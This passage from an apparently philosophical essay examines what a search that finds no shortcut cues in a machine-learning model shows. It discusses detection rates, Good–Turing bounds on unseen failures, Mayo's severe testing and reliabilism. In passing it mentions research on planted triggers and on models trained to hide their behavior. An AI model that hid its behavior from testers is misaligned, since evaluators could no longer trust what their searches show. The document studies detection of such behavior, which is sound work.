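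Other differences can make natural cues easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide their behavior, but a classifier that relies on grass has had no such training. A natural shortcut may also affect a large share of inputs, as word overlap does in MNLI, while a trigger planted in 1 of 3,000 images rarely appears. The strong link between a planted cue and the output still seems the more serious problem, because most searches look for large changes in output. It is also the easiest to correct, by planting weaker cues.

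A tester who relies on a search's success rate with planted cues could greatly underestimate the chance that a model has a shortcut when the search finds nothing. For example, if the search finds 95% of planted cues but only 60% of natural ones, the tester would estimate that chance at 2% when it is 15%.

Researchers can check a search against natural cues that another method has already confirmed. If one search has confirmed 15 cues and a differently designed search finds nine of them, the second search's detection rate on cues like those is about 60%. This estimate will be too high if both searches favour the same easy cues, as the two proposers that Ravuru and Srivastava tried may well have done.

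### Estimating the rate of unseen failures

A developer can avoid the problem of representative cues by instead estimating how likely the next user is to meet a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. Ecologists similarly estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. The classic estimate, called Good–Turing, is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 1,000 test sessions include eight kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimate is 0.8%.

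In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this into an upper bound that developers can check after every session, stopping when it is low enough. An ordinary confidence bound would lose its guarantee if used this way.

The method works like a bet. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least *u*, a gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and after each session multiplies it by

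1 + λ(*u* − *N*)

where *N* is 1 if the session revealed a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the stake. If the true chance is *u* or more, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large fortune is evidence that the chance is lower. With *u* at 1% and λ at 0.5, about 600 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure multiply the fortune by 20, enough to reject 1% with 95% confidence. The full method averages over many stakes and starting times, because the chance falls as testing reveals more failures.

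The guarantee covers only the kinds of input that the developer samples. If 99% of the test photographs show cows on grass, a classifier that relies on grass will rarely fail, and the bound will correctly be low, but it won't apply to a customer whose photographs show cows in a desert. Li, Hays and colleagues extend the method to deployments that differ from the test, but only if the difference is known. The method also counts only failures, so it doesn't detect a shortcut that has so far given the right answers.

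A search that finds nothing can be strong evidence about how often a model fails. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without a harmful answer favour a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, and describes this as 1.4 times the evidence from a single failure. But one failure in 520 also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a rate of 1% would normally produce around five. The comparison therefore doesn't undermine the asymmetry between hits and misses. One confirmed hit is enough to show that a model uses a cue at all.

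### Severe tests and unconceived cues

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2004) argues that failing to detect an error is a good indication that it is absent only if the test would very probably have detected it. She calls such a test severe. On her account, a search with a 60% detection rate tests the claim "this model uses no such shortcut" only moderately well, and a search that can't detect the shortcut doesn't test the claim at all.

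The claim that a model uses no shortcut can be probable without being well tested. Suppose one tester starts with a 30% suspicion that there is a shortcut and runs a search that finds 95% of shortcuts, while another starts at 5% and runs one that finds 60%. If neither search finds anything, both testers should put the chance of a shortcut at about 2%, but the second tester's confidence comes mostly from their low initial suspicion. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones, and by her standard only the first tester has good evidence that there is no shortcut.

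Her critics reply that ignoring the starting probability is a mistake. They have a point when someone is deciding whether to deploy a model, because that decision should depend on the final 2%, however the tester reached it. But a starting probability for hidden shortcuts is often little more than a guess. A report that states the detection rate is more useful than one that gives only a conclusion, because readers can apply their own starting probability.

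Severity matters for hits too. Mayo (2025) points out that flexible methods make it easy to find impressive but spurious effects. A search over 3,000 concepts will find something by chance, so a hit counts as confirmed only after it passes a test on new inputs that it would probably have failed if the effect were an accident.

The claim that a model uses no shortcuts of any kind is much harder to test severely. Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), a work of philosophy of science, gives a reason to doubt claims of this form. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. Stanford argues from the history of science that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals, including ones that later scientists accepted. He thinks today's scientists are probably in the same position, and calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

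The history of shortcut testing is short, but it fits his pattern, and each discovery is a reason to expect others. HANS did not test for the reverse bias at low overlap, and nobody had listed a view down a receding railway track as a cue for freight cars.

Scientists can't test a theory until somebody has thought of it, but an automated search can change a cue that nobody has conceived of, as PGD did with the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. The tester still has to choose a space in which the cue can change, and has to notice the result. Automated search therefore reduces Stanford's problem for cues inside that space. But somebody still has to imagine the space, and Stanford would expect it to leave things out.

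### Robustness within a stated range

One response is to stop making the unrestricted claim. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a model "robust" is incomplete until someone specifies four things: the target that should stay stable, the modifier that changes, the range of changes, and the tolerance. In their notation, a target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* if

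*d*(*T*, *T* after setting *M* to *m*) ≤ α for every *m* in the range

where *d* measures the change in the target and α is the tolerance. For the cow classifier, the target might be its accuracy, the modifier the background, the range 50 named landscapes and the tolerance two percentage points.

The claim covers every landscape, so a single one that lowers accuracy by ten points would make it false, however rare that landscape is. In a small range, a tester can check every possibility, as with the 2,989 combinations of rotations and shifts described earlier. The detection rate there is 100%, and the tester doesn't need planted cues to measure it. In a norm ball, the tester needs either a mathematical proof or an estimate of how often the search misses.

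Freiesleben and Grote think a universal range makes little sense, because every model does worse under some conditions. In their view, the user should choose the range by asking which changes might occur and which worst case needs a guarantee. This advice is sensible for deciding where a model is safe to use, but less helpful for finding unsuspected cues, because the user may leave out the change that matters for the same reason a test designer would.

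### The regress of search spaces

If a search that finds nothing is informative only when the search space was suitable, the tester needs a reason to believe that it was. The tester can safely leave out a change if the model doesn't respond to it, but checking this requires searching a larger space, which leaves out other changes that need the same check. Trying to build the ideal space doesn't avoid the problem, since Tramèr and colleagues proved that an aligned distance is as hard to construct as a perfect model.

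Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, face the same kind of regress with computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that researchers may still trust the results if the simulation is a reliable process, and they name four sources of support: checks against mathematics and measurements, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán later extended this position, called computational reliabilism, to machine learning.

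Traditional reliabilists require a process to be reliable, but they don't require a person to show that it is. Durán and Formanek find this unsatisfactory because scientists do ask why they should trust a method. So they require each source of support to be reliable too, which creates a chain of justifications, and they admit that they can't say where it ends. For a search, the detection rate on planted cues is one source of support, but it depends on how closely planted cues resemble natural ones, and that resemblance needs its own justification.

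A search assumes less than a hand-picked test. Someone who writes a test for grass suspects that the model uses grass, and must also be able to change the grass. Someone who searches over backgrounds needs to assume only that, if the background contains a cue, some perturbation in the search space will change it. This assumption can hold for thousands of cues at once, as in the norm-ball searches that exposed non-robust features.

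A search can reveal a cue only if some change within the search space alters that cue. A confirmed hit proves that this assumption holds, but any conclusion drawn from a search that finds nothing still depends on it. Even a weak assumption can be false. For example, a norm-ball search keeps each changed input close to the original, so it can't change the colour of the grass enough to reveal that a model relies on it.

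Checking for missed cues can go on indefinitely, so testers need a practical point at which to stop. They can stop when the search space covers every change expected in use, when the detection rate is high enough for the decision at hand, or when wider searches no longer find new cues. Stopping at any of these points is reasonable but could turn out to be a mistake.

### What reliabilists and explanationists can conclude

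For a reliabilist, a confirmed shortcut limits where the model can be trusted. A classifier that relies on grass may still be reliable on a dairy farm in Ireland. Paul Humphreys has argued against reliabilism that one grave error, such as identifying the wrong person as a criminal suspect, can be enough to stop us calling an algorithm reliable, however rare such errors are. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection. But even if he is right about isolated errors, a shortcut is more serious, because we can expect further errors wherever the cue doesn't match the right answer.

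A search that finds nothing gives a reliabilist some support for the model, in proportion to the search's detection rate and only over the range searched. This support fits well among the sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek list, which include a good record in use.

Explanationists such as Vandenburgh require a model to base its decisions on the right features, so they take shortcuts more seriously. If the classifier labels a photograph "cow" because of the grass, they deny that its users know the answer is right, even on the dairy farm. But if changing the animal's shape changes the answer and changing the background doesn't, the search has found direct evidence that the model uses the right feature.

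An explanationist learns little from a null result alone. Ruling out wrong reasons one by one doesn't establish that the model has the right one, particularly when nobody can list all the wrong ones. An explanationist should therefore want searches that report every cue they find, including legitimate ones, whereas a search that reports only failures is enough for a reliabilist.
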